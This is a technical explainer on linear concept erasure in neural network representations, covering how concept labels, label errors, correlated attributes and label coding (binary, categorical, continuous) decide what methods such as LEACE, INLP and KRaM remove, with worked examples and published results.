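# How Labeled Data Defines the Concept That Concept Erasure Removes

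## What concept erasure is and how its target is specified

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that change the internal vectors of a neural network so that a simple classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. Researchers use it for fairness, when a system that sorts job applications should not act on gender, and for interpretability, when they want to delete one concept and see how the network's behaviour changes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to privacy. A hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays may want to hide patient information that the recipients do not need. In each case, people specify the concept with data, using a column of labels, a list of words, or two sets of contrasting texts.

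Much of the research uses the same dataset of short web biographies. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 of them in English from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The dataset gives each biography one of 28 professions, ranging in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors, and one of two genders, inferred from pronouns. The profession comes from the opening sentence, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text. In a made-up example, the classifier has to identify Nancy Lee as a nurse from a biography that says she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and has worked for years in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes.

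### Representations, probes and projections

A neural network turns a text like this into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, and does its further calculations on that list, which is called the representation and written x. The individual numbers need not stand for anything a person could name, but texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. If each biography is pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number, similar biographies tend to lie close together.

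A direction in that space is a set of weights. Multiplying each number in the representation by its weight and adding the products gives the biography's position along the direction. If the sums are high for biographies of women and low for biographies of men, the direction carries information about gender. A probe is a simple classifier that learns such weights from labeled representations. Training adjusts the weights until the sum predicts the label as well as it can. The biographies have two relevant labels, the concept label z (here the recorded gender) and the task label y (here the recorded profession).

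Deleting a direction means subtracting from every representation the part that lies along it, an operation called a projection. In the simplest case, the subtraction runs along the direction w itself, and if w has length 1, the new vector is x − (x·w)w, where x·w is the weighted sum just described. Suppose representations had only two coordinates, the first for gendered words and the second for hospital vocabulary, and Nancy Lee's biography sat at (2, 1). Deleting the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which removes the gendered words and keeps the hospital vocabulary intact. Deleting the slanted direction (0.8, 0.6) changes both coordinates. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the part to subtract is (1.76, 1.32), which leaves (0.24, −0.32). The directions that a projection deletes form its kernel, and the directions in which its output lies form its range. If an erasure method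 treats several directions as the concept, together they make up the concept subspace. If it treats only one as the concept, that is the concept direction.

Erasure is usually judged by linear guardedness. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) describes this as the condition that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a trivial one that ignores the representation and uses only the proportions of the labels. Whatever a classifier can still predict about the concept after erasure is called leakage, while damage to information about something else, such as profession, is called interference.

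### What the methods take as input

The best-known erasure methods differ in their machinery and hardly at all in what a user has to supply.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tests adversarial removal, a method that uses texts labeled for both a task and a protected attribute. The method trains a network on the task while training a second classifier to predict the attribute from the network's representation, and it adjusts the network so that this classifier fails.

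Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), takes already computed representations and attribute labels. It trains a linear probe to predict the label, removes the probe's direction from the representations, and repeats with a new probe on the result.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also takes representations and attribute labels. SAL deletes the directions in which the representations covary most strongly with the labels.

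Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE; Belrose et al., 2023) takes a set of representations and their concept labels. It uses a formula, with no probe to train, to find the smallest change to the representations, in mean squared distance, that makes them linearly guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the labels from them better than a constant guess.

All of these methods take labels of the concept rather than a definition of it. If a user gave LEACE the profession column instead of the gender column, it would erase profession. Two users with quite different ideas of gender would get identical erasers if their labels agreed on every biography. He and colleagues write that "Fitting any eraser requires labels of Z". The labels also affect texts that have none. In the setting that He and colleagues describe, a data holder fits the eraser once on its own labeled data and then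 applies it to every vector it releases.

### Seed words, labeled examples and contrast sets

The oldest of the three ways to specify a target uses seed words, pairs such as *she* and *he*. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied it to word embeddings, which are tables that give each word one vector. They took ten female–male pairs, among them *woman* and *man*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*, and subtracted one vector of each pair from the other. They defined the gender direction as the single direction that accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. They used ten pairs because the words in any one pair can differ in more than gender. For example, *man* is also an exclamation and a verb, and *grandfather* can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while *grandmother* is not used that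 way. They also had to decide which words to change. In their view, *nurse* should lose its gender component, while *brother* and *businesswoman*, which are gendered by definition, should keep theirs.

Instead of choosing words to define a concept, researchers can supply labeled examples. Each text comes with a recorded value of the concept, as in the biographies, and the method finds the directions that go with that value. Ravfogel and colleagues count this as an advantage over picking one or a few gender directions by intuition. But labels can themselves be derived from chosen words. When the same researchers tested INLP on word embeddings, they had no independent gender label for words, so they measured how far each word lay along the direction from *she* to *he*. They labeled the 7,500 most extreme words on each side as male-biased and female-biased, and another 7,500 near the middle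 as neutral. Shao and colleagues built their labels for word embeddings in the same way, without the neutral class. The method in these tests learns from thousands of examples, but their gender labels all depend on one pair of pronouns.

A contrast set consists of two groups of texts, often matched in pairs, that are meant to differ only in the concept. De-Arteaga and colleagues made one to test whether a profession classifier would change its answer. They copied their test biographies, removed the first names and swapped pronouns such as *he* and *she*, leaving the rest unchanged. Matched texts can also define a target for erasure. One averages the representations of each group and deletes the direction that joins the two averages. Group membership serves as the label. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed this deletion for groups of any origin in *Better Hit the Nail on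 the Head than Beat around the Bush*, and called it Mean Projection. Where the pairs match well, hospital vocabulary appears equally in both groups and cancels out of the difference. But the edits decide what the concept is, so if they swap only pronouns, the concept does not include words like *husband*.

### Intended concept, concept label and spurious correlates

The Nancy Lee example includes an intended concept, a concept label and spurious correlates. The intended concept is the attribute the user wants to remove, as the user understands it, perhaps the fact that the subject is a woman. The concept label is the single recorded value "female", which in this dataset comes from the word *she*. A spurious correlate is anything that varies with the label in the data but isn't part of the intended concept. If most nurses in the data are women, then patient support and diabetes care are spurious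 correlates. Correlates within one text may point in opposite directions. Women make up only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion of the biographies, so the mention of surgery could well count as a sign of a man.

Some words are harder to sort. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and pronouns, their gender classifier relied most on the words *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. *Mother* looks like part of gender on most understandings. *Husband* is less clear, since men have husbands too, and *women* may refer to somebody's patients. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected two lists of gendered words from crowd workers, one of words gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and one of stereotypes, such as *sewing*. A list of this sort records where somebody drew the line between a concept and its correlates, which a column with the values "female" and "male"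 does not.

### Two readings of "the concept"

Unless we specify what counts as gender, a request to erase it from a representation can mean at least two things. It can mean removing everything that helps predict the gender label (the predictive reading), or removing only what would change if the person's gender were different (the causal reading).

Linear guardedness assumes the predictive reading, because its definition refers to the concept only through its label. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) adopts this reading explicitly. It defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, so that gender is the set of its labels, though it adds that other definitions exist. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gives the clearest statement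 of the causal reading. It calls a feature of the representation, meaning one of its coordinates, "concept-causal" if the feature's value changes when we change the value of the concept and let the text change accordingly. On this account, removal succeeds if no concept-causal features remain and the features that serve the main task are unharmed. Kumar and colleagues would rather leave some concept features in place than lose task features that merely correlate with the concept.

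The two-coordinate version of Nancy Lee's biography shows how much these targets can differ. Suppose that biographies labeled female average 0.8 higher than the others on gendered words and 0.6 higher on hospital vocabulary, because the data contain many female nurses. Mean Projection then deletes the direction (0.8, 0.6). The two group averages become equal, which satisfies the predictive reading. But Nancy's biography moves from (2, 1) to (0.24, −0.32), so it loses the evidence that she works in a hospital, which the causal reading requires it to keep. If Nancy were a man with the same career, only the gendered words would change, so under the causal reading the direction to delete is (1, 0), which moves her biography to (0, 1). The female group then still averages 0.6 higher on hospital vocabulary, and a probe can use that difference to predict the label better than a constant guess, so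 the predictive reading is not satisfied. If the data had contained equally many men and women in hospital jobs, the difference between the averages would have been (0.8, 0), and the direction to delete would have been the same under both readings.

The right reading depends partly on the purpose. For a hiring system, there is a good argument for the predictive reading. Elazar and Goldberg note that leaving a protected attribute out of a system's input is not enough, because other features correlate with it and can stand in for it. Belrose and colleagues argue more generally that a model can use a concept only if its internal vectors carry information about it, so removing that information prevents the model from using the concept. Somebody who wants to know whether a network relies on gender itself needs the causal reading, because if erasure also removes hospital vocabulary, a drop in performance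 doesn't show that the network relied on gender.

The causal reading may require knowledge that nobody has. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that for most sensitive concepts one cannot know which change to the text corresponds to a change in the concept. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran into the same problem with their swapped biographies, which show what a classifier would predict if the text used the other gender's pronouns. They write that it is arguably more interesting to ask what it would predict if the subject were of the other gender, but that they could not answer this without also changing every other factor that correlates with gender. The imaginary male Nancy with an identical career is a stipulation, since a man might have taken another job or described the same job in other words.

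The predictive reading also leaves open the group within which the representation should fail to predict the label. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a whole dataset can be guarded for gender while a classifier can still tell men from women among the nurses alone. Work by He and colleagues separates two sources of information about the label. If most nurses in a dataset are women, the word "nurse" already gives a strong hint of Nancy Lee's gender without the representation, which they call imputation. Conditional leakage is what the representation tells somebody who already knows that she is a nurse. An eraser fitted across all the biographies and one fitted within each profession would use the same gender labels but would generally remove different things.

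## What the labels determine in the mathematics of linear erasure

Linear erasure uses the labels only to compute the covariance between the representation and the concept label. For one coordinate and the gender label, the covariance is the average, over all biographies, of the coordinate's deviation from its mean times the label's deviation from its mean. It is positive if biographies with the higher label value tend to score higher on the coordinate, and zero if the two groups score the same on average. The covariances for all the coordinates form the cross-covariance Σxz, a column with one number per coordinate.

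If the label takes the values 0 and 1, a short calculation gives

Σxz = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀),

where p is the share of biographies labeled 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the average representations of the two groups. So for a binary label, the cross-covariance points along the line that joins the two group averages, and it is zero exactly when the averages coincide.

### Zero covariance and linear guardedness

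Belrose and colleagues prove that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if Σxz is zero. If women's and men's biographies have the same average representation, the two groups also have the same average score under any linear classifier, because the score is a weighted sum plus a constant. The usual training losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex, so the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality). Replacing every score in a group with the group's average therefore cannot raise the loss. Everyone then has the same score, which amounts to a constant guess, so no linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess.

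If the averages differ in some direction, a linear classifier can get a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess by giving that direction a very small weight, with the sign that raises women's scores relative to men's. This works because the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at the best constant guess only if the averages are equal. A guarded representation must therefore have equal averages. *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, starts from the same equivalence and treats erasure as a problem of controlling covariance.

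The equivalence restricts which linear erasers can work. A linear eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Adding a constant does not affect covariance, so the covariance of the erased representation with the label is PΣxz. Guardedness requires PΣxz = 0, so the kernel of P must contain Σxz. (With more than two label values, Σxz has several columns, and the kernel must contain their column space, which is the set of all their linear combinations.) For the biographies, any linear eraser that achieves guardedness must delete the direction from the men's average to the women's average. Mean Projection deletes only this direction, and SAL is the same method when the label is binary.

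### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy PΣxz = 0. The matrix of zeros does, and it erases everything else too. LEACE uses the eraser with the smallest mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

The formula subtracts the average representation μ from x, then whitens the result by multiplying it by W, a matrix computed from the coordinates' covariance matrix Σxx. Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each one variance 1. In the whitened space, the direction associated with the label is WΣxz, and the orthogonal projection Q keeps only the part of a vector along that direction. Multiplying this part by W⁺, the (pseudo)inverse of W, undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

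Whitening helps because coordinates unrelated to the label can restore some of what the deletion removes. Belrose and colleagues show this with four data points. The first coordinate x₁ and the label z each take the values −1 and 1, independently of each other, and the second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ covaries with the label, so the kernel must contain (0, 1). Setting x₂ to zero erases the label with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces x₂ with x₁, which erases the label just as completely but keeps the part of x₂ that came from x₁, so the mean squared change is 1.

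For a binary label, the formula reduces to subtracting a multiple of Σxz from each representation. The multiple is proportional to the best least-squares prediction of the label from that representation, so LEACE most changes the representations of biographies whose gender is easiest to predict linearly.

Only Σxz involves the labels. Computing μ and Σxx requires only unlabeled text, and they affect how the output is arranged (the range) but not which directions disappear (the kernel). Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections share a kernel, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions. An invertible linear map connects the two outputs, so both contain the same linear information. For such classifiers, LEACE, SAL and Mean Projection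 therefore remove the same information about profession, and the labeled sample alone determines which information that is. The range does matter when training includes a penalty or when the layers after the eraser stay frozen, as in most interventions on language models. Holstege and colleagues use this in their method, SPLICE, which chooses the range to preserve the covariance with a task label.

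The guarantee covers the sample used to compute Σxz. On new data from the same source, the estimated direction is slightly off, and some difference between the group averages remains, as Naowarat and colleagues observed when they tested LEACE on unseen examples. The squared length of this difference, measured in the whitened space, is proportional to the number of coordinates divided by the number of labeled examples, according to an estimate by He and colleagues. More labeled data from the same source reduces this error, but more data does not help if it comes from a population with a different mix of people.

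### An example with two coordinates

In an invented example, each biography has two coordinates, x₁ for gendered words and x₂ for hospital vocabulary. The concept label z is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the task label y is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Half of the people are women and half are nurses. The coordinates are x₁ = z + noise and x₂ = y + noise, and the noise in each is independent of everything else. Someone who wants to erase only gender would delete the direction (1, 0).

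If gender and profession are unrelated (κ = 0.5), women and men have the same average score on hospital vocabulary, so Σxz = (1, 0) and the eraser deletes the intended direction. If instead 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are professors (κ = 0.9), the covariance of x₂ with z becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Then Σxz = (1, 0.8), and the deleted direction tilts about 39 degrees toward hospital vocabulary. The tilt comes only from the changed mix of people in the sample, since every gender label is still correct and the texts express gender in the same way as before.

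He and colleagues give a general formula for this tilt. It splits Σxz into the average covariance between representation and concept label within the task groups, and a part due to the task label. The second part is the difference between the task groups' average representations, multiplied by the difference in how common the concept is in the groups and by a factor for the groups' sizes. In the example, the covariance within professions is (0.36, 0), which points along gendered words as intended, and the remaining (0.64, 0.8) comes from profession.

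Erasure at κ = 0.9 leaves only the direction at right angles to (1, 0.8), which has unit vector (−0.62, 0.78). What remains of each biography is the single number −0.62x₁ + 0.78x₂. This number has zero covariance with gender and a covariance of 0.28 with profession, compared with 1 for x₂. LEACE would scale and arrange the number differently but keep the same combination of x₁ and x₂. The table gives the number's average for each group of people.

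| Group | Share of data at κ = 0.9 | Share of data at κ = 0.5 | Average surviving value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 45% | 25% | 0.16 |
| Women, professors | 5% | 25% | −1.41 |
| Men, nurses | 5% | 25% | 1.41 |
| Men, professors | 45% | 25% | −0.16 |

The women's average is zero at κ = 0.9 because there are nine nurses at 0.16 for every professor at −1.41, and the men's average is zero by symmetry. This cancellation depends on the nine-to-one mix. If a user applies the same eraser to new data with κ = 0.5, the women's average becomes −0.62 and the men's 0.62. The covariance with gender is then −0.62, so a linear classifier trained on the new data can predict gender again.

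So the one dataset caused erasure to remove both too much and too little. Before erasure, the average nurse and the average professor were 2 apart on hospital vocabulary, for women and men alike. Afterwards, a typical nurse (a woman) and a typical professor (a man) are only 0.31 apart. Yet gendered words still have a weight of −0.62 in the number that survives erasure. Their effect is visible even in the original sample, where female nurses average 0.16 and male nurses 1.41.

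No other linear eraser would have avoided this without also removing the linear information about the task. He and colleagues prove that if the task and concept labels are associated, and the task groups in a linearly guarded representation still differ on average, then the representation must still covary with the concept within at least one task group.

They also test a real case where the association has nearly the same strength as in the example. In a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of the images without one. They erased the concept of a tube and measured how well a linear classifier could still detect collapsed lungs. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). LEACE reduced the AUROC from 0.907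 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without one, just as the typical nurse in the example became hard to tell from the typical professor.

The X-rays also show insufficient removal, though the remaining linear signal is modest. A linear classifier given the diagnosis along with the erased vectors could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, at an AUROC of 0.606. Some of this signal came from sampling error. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they released, so that its guarantee held exactly for them, the AUROC was 0.564 for patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 for patients with one.

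The two-coordinate example also makes erasure look more harmful to the task than it often is. A real representation has hundreds of coordinates, and a classifier can usually find information about the task in several of them. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of the biographies in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the accuracy of predicting the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The two-coordinate example shows which way the labels shift the deleted direction, but the harm to the task has to be measured.

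### Random and systematic label errors

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. Real labels contain mistakes, and how those mistakes affect the deleted direction depends on whether they are related to anything else in the text.

Suppose each gender label, coded as −1 or 1, flips with probability e regardless of what the biography contains. The recorded label of a person with true label z then averages (1 − e)z − ez = (1 − 2e)z, so random flips multiply Σxz by 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, this shortens Σxz and leaves its direction unchanged. With 10% of the labels flipped in the example at κ = 0.5, Σxz goes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0). LEACE depends only on the direction of Σxz, so it produces the same eraser as before.

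This result appeared in research on classification before LEACE. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) derives the factor 1 − 2e for the label-weighted average of the representations, which equals Σxz when the representations average to zero. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) concludes that a classifier built from this average makes the same predictions with noisy labels as with clean ones.

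The error rate may also differ between the two labels. For this case, *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) corrects the label-weighted average by dividing by 1 − p₋ − p₊, where p₋ and p₊ are the two flip rates. The covariance is multiplied by this same factor. The gap between the rates adds a constant to the average label, which doesn't affect the covariance. If a rule for inferring gender from pronouns mislabeled 20% of the women and 5% of the men, at random within each group, Σxz would shrink to 75% of its length and point the same way.

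Random label errors still make the direction of Σxz harder to estimate from a finite sample, because they shrink Σxz without shrinking the chance variation in its estimate. At e = 0.4, they multiply Σxz by 0.2, so a user would need about 25 times as many labeled examples to estimate the direction equally well.

Label errors that depend on another feature can change the deleted direction. The recorded label is the true label plus an error, so the cross-covariance is Σxz plus the covariance of the representation with the error. If the error correlates with another feature, this sum has a component along that feature. In the example at κ = 0.5, suppose the labelers record 40% of the male nurses as women and make no other mistakes. Male nurses are a quarter of the data, so 10% of the labels are wrong, as with random flips at e = 0.1. But the cross-covariance is now (0.8, 0.2), which tilts the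 deleted direction 14 degrees toward hospital vocabulary, even though women and men in the data hold the same jobs in equal numbers. The labels are 90% accurate in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires checking which people are mislabeled.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in steering, where researchers add a direction to a network's representations to change its behaviour. In this case, the direction is the difference between the average representation of examples the model gets right and the average of those it gets wrong. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). If most of the failures belong to one answer, the two groups also differ in their answers, and the direction mainly captures a preference for one answer.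 A direction taken from a principal component analysis of the same data failed in the same way. One remedy the paper lists is to balance the answers within each group, which cancels this preference.

### Accuracy and nonlinear classifiers

Equal group averages limit how far a classifier can reduce its loss, but not necessarily how accurate it can be. In the two-coordinate example at κ = 0.9 without noise, guessing "woman" whenever the surviving number is above zero is right for 90% of the people, even though the representation is linearly guarded and a constant guess would be right for 50%. The rule works because the sign of the surviving number still shows a person's profession, and 90% of the people are women who are nurses or men who are professors. Under the convex losses in the theorem, the rule has no advantage over a constant guess because its rare mistakes lie nine times as far from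 zero as its correct guesses. If the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule is right for about 56% of the people.

An ordinary probe would not find this rule. He and colleagues point out that a logistic-regression probe fitted to its optimum on the data used for LEACE gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A chance-level result from such a probe shows only that the software computed the erasure correctly, and provides no evidence about other classifiers or other data.

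The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that on some coordinate all men score 0, while half of the women score −1 and half score 1. Both groups average 0, so the coordinate's covariance with gender is zero and LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a classifier that uses distance from zero can still separate women from men without error. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with two groups of two points, which a curved boundary still separates after LEACE.

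This happens with real representations too. He and colleagues ran LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using four vision models. On photographs not used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier detected the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903, so most of the information about the attribute remained in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

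Despite the guarantee, a system made of linear classifiers can recover an erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* warns that information about the concept may leak even when the classifier that uses the representation is log-linear, the kind that the erasure defends against. Belrose and colleagues mention one way this can happen, in which a classifier for several professions turns its scores into probabilities, a nonlinear step, and a second classifier can then recover the erased concept from those probabilities.

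Removing more directions can strengthen erasure, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that strong erasure often means neutralising a large subspace, which may make the representations less useful for other purposes. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suggest that, in the worst case, a representation could carry the concept in encrypted form.

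## Binary, multi-valued and continuous labels

A linear eraser that achieves guardedness must delete the column space of Σxz, so it must delete at least as many directions as Σxz has independent columns. Those columns depend on how the concept label is coded. Age, for example, can be coded as two groups, five categories or a number, and each coding gives a different eraser even if the intended concept stays the same.

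### How many directions a label removes

For a label with k categories, the usual coding has one column per category, which contains 1 for the texts in that category and 0 for all others. The matching column of Σxz is pⱼ(mⱼ − μ), where pⱼ is the share of texts in category j, mⱼ is their average representation and μ is the average of all texts. The k columns sum to zero because the group averages, weighted by their shares, add up to μ, so at most k − 1 columns point in independent directions. Erasing a label with two categories therefore removes one direction, and erasing the 28 professions in the biographies would remove at most 27. The number is lower if the group averages line up. For example, three averages on one straight line differ along only one direction. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses the same count when it runs LEACE as a preparatory step, which leaves d − k + 1 of the representation's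 d dimensions.

Erasing a concept labeled with a single column of numbers, such as ages, removes only one direction, however many different ages occur. When each category has its own column, a weighted sum of the columns can reproduce any rule that assigns a number to each category, so erasure removes the linear information about every such rule. A single column of ages can reproduce only rules in which each extra year adds the same amount.

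An eraser fitted to fine categories also guards every coarser grouping of them, because the column for a merged group is the sum of the columns for its parts. Fitting the eraser to a coarse grouping does not guarantee that it guards the fine categories.

### Two groups under one label

In an invented example, three groups A, B and C have average representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and B and C are equally common. The label records only "A" or "not A". The texts labeled "not A" average (1, 0.5), so the eraser deletes the direction (1, 0.5). An orthogonal projection leaves only each text's position along (−0.45, 0.89), where the group averages are −0.45 for B, 0 for A and 0.45 for C. The distance between B and C falls from 1 to 0.89, and A is midway between them.

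If the two-way label instead records "B" or "not B", and A and C are equally common, the averages of A and C stay 1.41 apart, as they were originally, and B's average ends up midway between them. Erasure with a three-category label deletes both directions, which brings all three averages to the same point.

The proportions within the merged group also matter. If there are nine texts from B for every text from C, the "not A" average moves to (1, 0.1). After erasure, A sits at 0, B at −0.10 and C at 0.90, so A and B are close together, while C, the smaller part of the merged group, remains easy to recognise. Checking the result with the same two-way label would not reveal this, because the "not A" texts still average 0, the same as the A texts.

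### Recovering a binary concept from a multiclass prediction

A linear classifier with a single threshold cannot separate A from the other two groups in the example, because A is in the middle, but a linear classifier that chooses among three classes can. If t is the surviving number, class B can have the score −t, class C the score t and class A the constant score 0.2. The highest score then picks the right group for all three averages, and the predicted class shows whether the text belongs to A.

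*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* analyses this kind of leak for a binary concept. The leak comes from the nonlinear step in which a multiclass model turns its scores into probabilities or picks the highest score. The boundary between any two classes is straight, but several boundaries together can divide the space into regions that no single boundary could separate.

The paper illustrates this with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, and a four-class model with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a large factor so that the model gives nearly all the probability to the quadrant containing the point. Suppose women occupy the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, men occupy the other two, and all four clusters are equally large and equally far from the centre. Women and men then have the same average, so the representation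 is linearly guarded, but the predicted quadrant identifies everyone's gender. The paper proves the same result for any data in which each such region contains only one value of the concept.

Guarding a representation works better with two classes. A second classifier that guesses gender from a yes-or-no answer can only repeat the answer, reverse it or ignore it. The answer comes from a threshold on a linear score, so the guess is also a threshold on that score, and it cannot predict gender if the representation is guarded against thresholds. This proof needs a stricter condition than ordinary linear guardedness, namely that no classifier restricted to two possible output probabilities can predict the concept. The noise-free example of nurses and professors at κ = 0.9 fails this condition, because a threshold beats a constant guess.

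The same paper also shows that if half the people are women, and no linear classifier beats a constant guess at gender by more than ε in accuracy, then any two-class linear model gives each answer to women and men at similar rates. The difference between the two groups' rates, summed over the two answers, is at most 4ε. This holds even if nearly all the nurses in the data are women.

The experiments used BERT representations of the biographies. The researchers erased gender with RLACE, which searches for an orthogonal projection that defeats a linear classifier trained against it. They then trained ordinary profession classifiers on the erased representations for 15 random pairs of professions, and the predictions revealed little about gender. Two-class models trained specifically to reveal gender revealed somewhat more, but still less than classifiers on the original representations.

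When the researchers allowed these adversarial models more classes, 4 to 8 were enough to recover gender perfectly. The models' classes did not correspond to professions, however. The experiment shows that at least one multiclass model can leak gender, but the researchers caution that common classifiers do not necessarily leak in the same way. The finding matters most to people who release erased representations and cannot control what others train on them.

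### Age as a number and as categories

Erasing a concept labeled with numbers can leave information that erasing it with categories would remove. In a second invented example, the ages 20, 40 and 60 are equally common, and one coordinate of the representation, which might stand for words about school-age children, is 1 for people aged 40 and 0 for everyone else. The deviations from the mean are −20, 0 and 20 for age and −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3 for the coordinate. Their products are 20/3, 0 and −20/3, so the covariance is zero. Erasing age as a number therefore leaves the coordinate unchanged, although it identifies every 40-year-old. Erasing age as three categories removes the coordinate, because its averages for the three groups, 0, 1 and 0, are not all equal.

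Grouping the ages into fewer bins is not a safe compromise. Suppose a second coordinate has the values 0, 1 and −1 at the three ages. The table shows which coordinates remain after erasure under each coding.

| Coding of age | Coordinate with values 0, 1, 0 | Coordinate with values 0, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Survives | Removed |
| "Under 30" or not | Removed | Survives |
| Three categories | Removed | Removed |

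The two-way label misses the second coordinate because that coordinate's values at 40 and 60 average to its value at 20. Adding a column of squared ages to the column of ages would let erasure remove both coordinates, since with three ages those two columns can express any rule that three categories can. With many different ages, expressing every such rule would take more columns, and erasure would remove another direction for each one.

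### Erasing scores without cutting them into categories

Most erasure methods expect categories, so users have to sort continuous labels into bins first. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) argues that binning often loses information and proposes KRaM, a method that needs only a measure of how similar two labels are. In slides about KRaM, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give income and age as examples of continuous concepts.

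KRaM trains a neural network to transform the representations. Its objective builds on the rate-distortion function, which counts the bits needed to store a set of vectors to a given precision and therefore grows as the vectors spread out. KRaM uses a weighted version:

R(Z|K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ ⊙ K)

Z holds the n transformed vectors, d is their number of coordinates, ε is the permitted error, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. K contains the similarity of every pair of labels. For categories, an entry is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. For numerical labels, the entry shrinks gradually as the difference between the labels grows. Training increases R(Z|K), which pushes apart the vectors of texts with similar labels, while a penalty keeps the unweighted spread R(Z) near its original value. If training succeeds, the distance between two texts' vectors no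 longer indicates how similar their labels are.

The user still has to decide what counts as similar. For ages, the width of the similarity curve determines whether 40 and 45 are treated as nearly the same or quite different. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues widened the curve on synthetic data, erasure first improved and then got worse. They attribute the decline to very wide curves making all labels look alike.

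The synthetic data had a label drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and representations with 100 coordinates, whose average and variance both equalled the label. The researchers also used the UCI Crimes dataset, which describes 1,994 communities in the United States in 1990, erasing the African American share of the population and predicting the number of violent crimes per capita. They compared KRaM with INLP, RLACE and FaRM, an earlier rate-distortion method for categories, fitting those three to binned labels. The table gives the mean squared error of a neural-network probe after erasure. The last column gives the average share of a community's nearest neighbours (the closest half of the dataset) that remain its nearest neighbours after erasure. Random representations would score 0.5.

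| Method | Synthetic: error on label | Crimes: error on population share | Crimes: error on crime rate | Crimes: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| INLP, binned | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.90 |
| RLACE, binned | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.81 |
| FaRM, binned | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.62 |
| KRaM | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.59 |
| KRaM, linear version | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.69 |

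Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues read the high errors as evidence that KRaM erases best. The synthetic result is weaker evidence than it looks. A label spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of about 0.083. INLP with bins already reaches that level. KRaM's error of 0.109 is worse than a constant guess, which suggests a badly fitted probe rather than further erasure. Even an error of 0.083 does not prove that the label is gone, because INLP only deletes directions. It should leave most of the variance in the remaining coordinates, and that variance still depends on the label.

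On the crime data, KRaM more than triples the error in predicting the population share, but it also raises the error in predicting the crime rate by 50%. The comparison doesn't include the error of a constant guess, so it is unclear how much information about the share is left.

A concept can also consist of several scores. In the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, each comment has separate scores for Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and other religions, so a comment can score on two religions, which a single category would not allow. Because the scores need not add up to a fixed total, the k − 1 rule does not apply, and a linear eraser may have to delete six directions for six scores.

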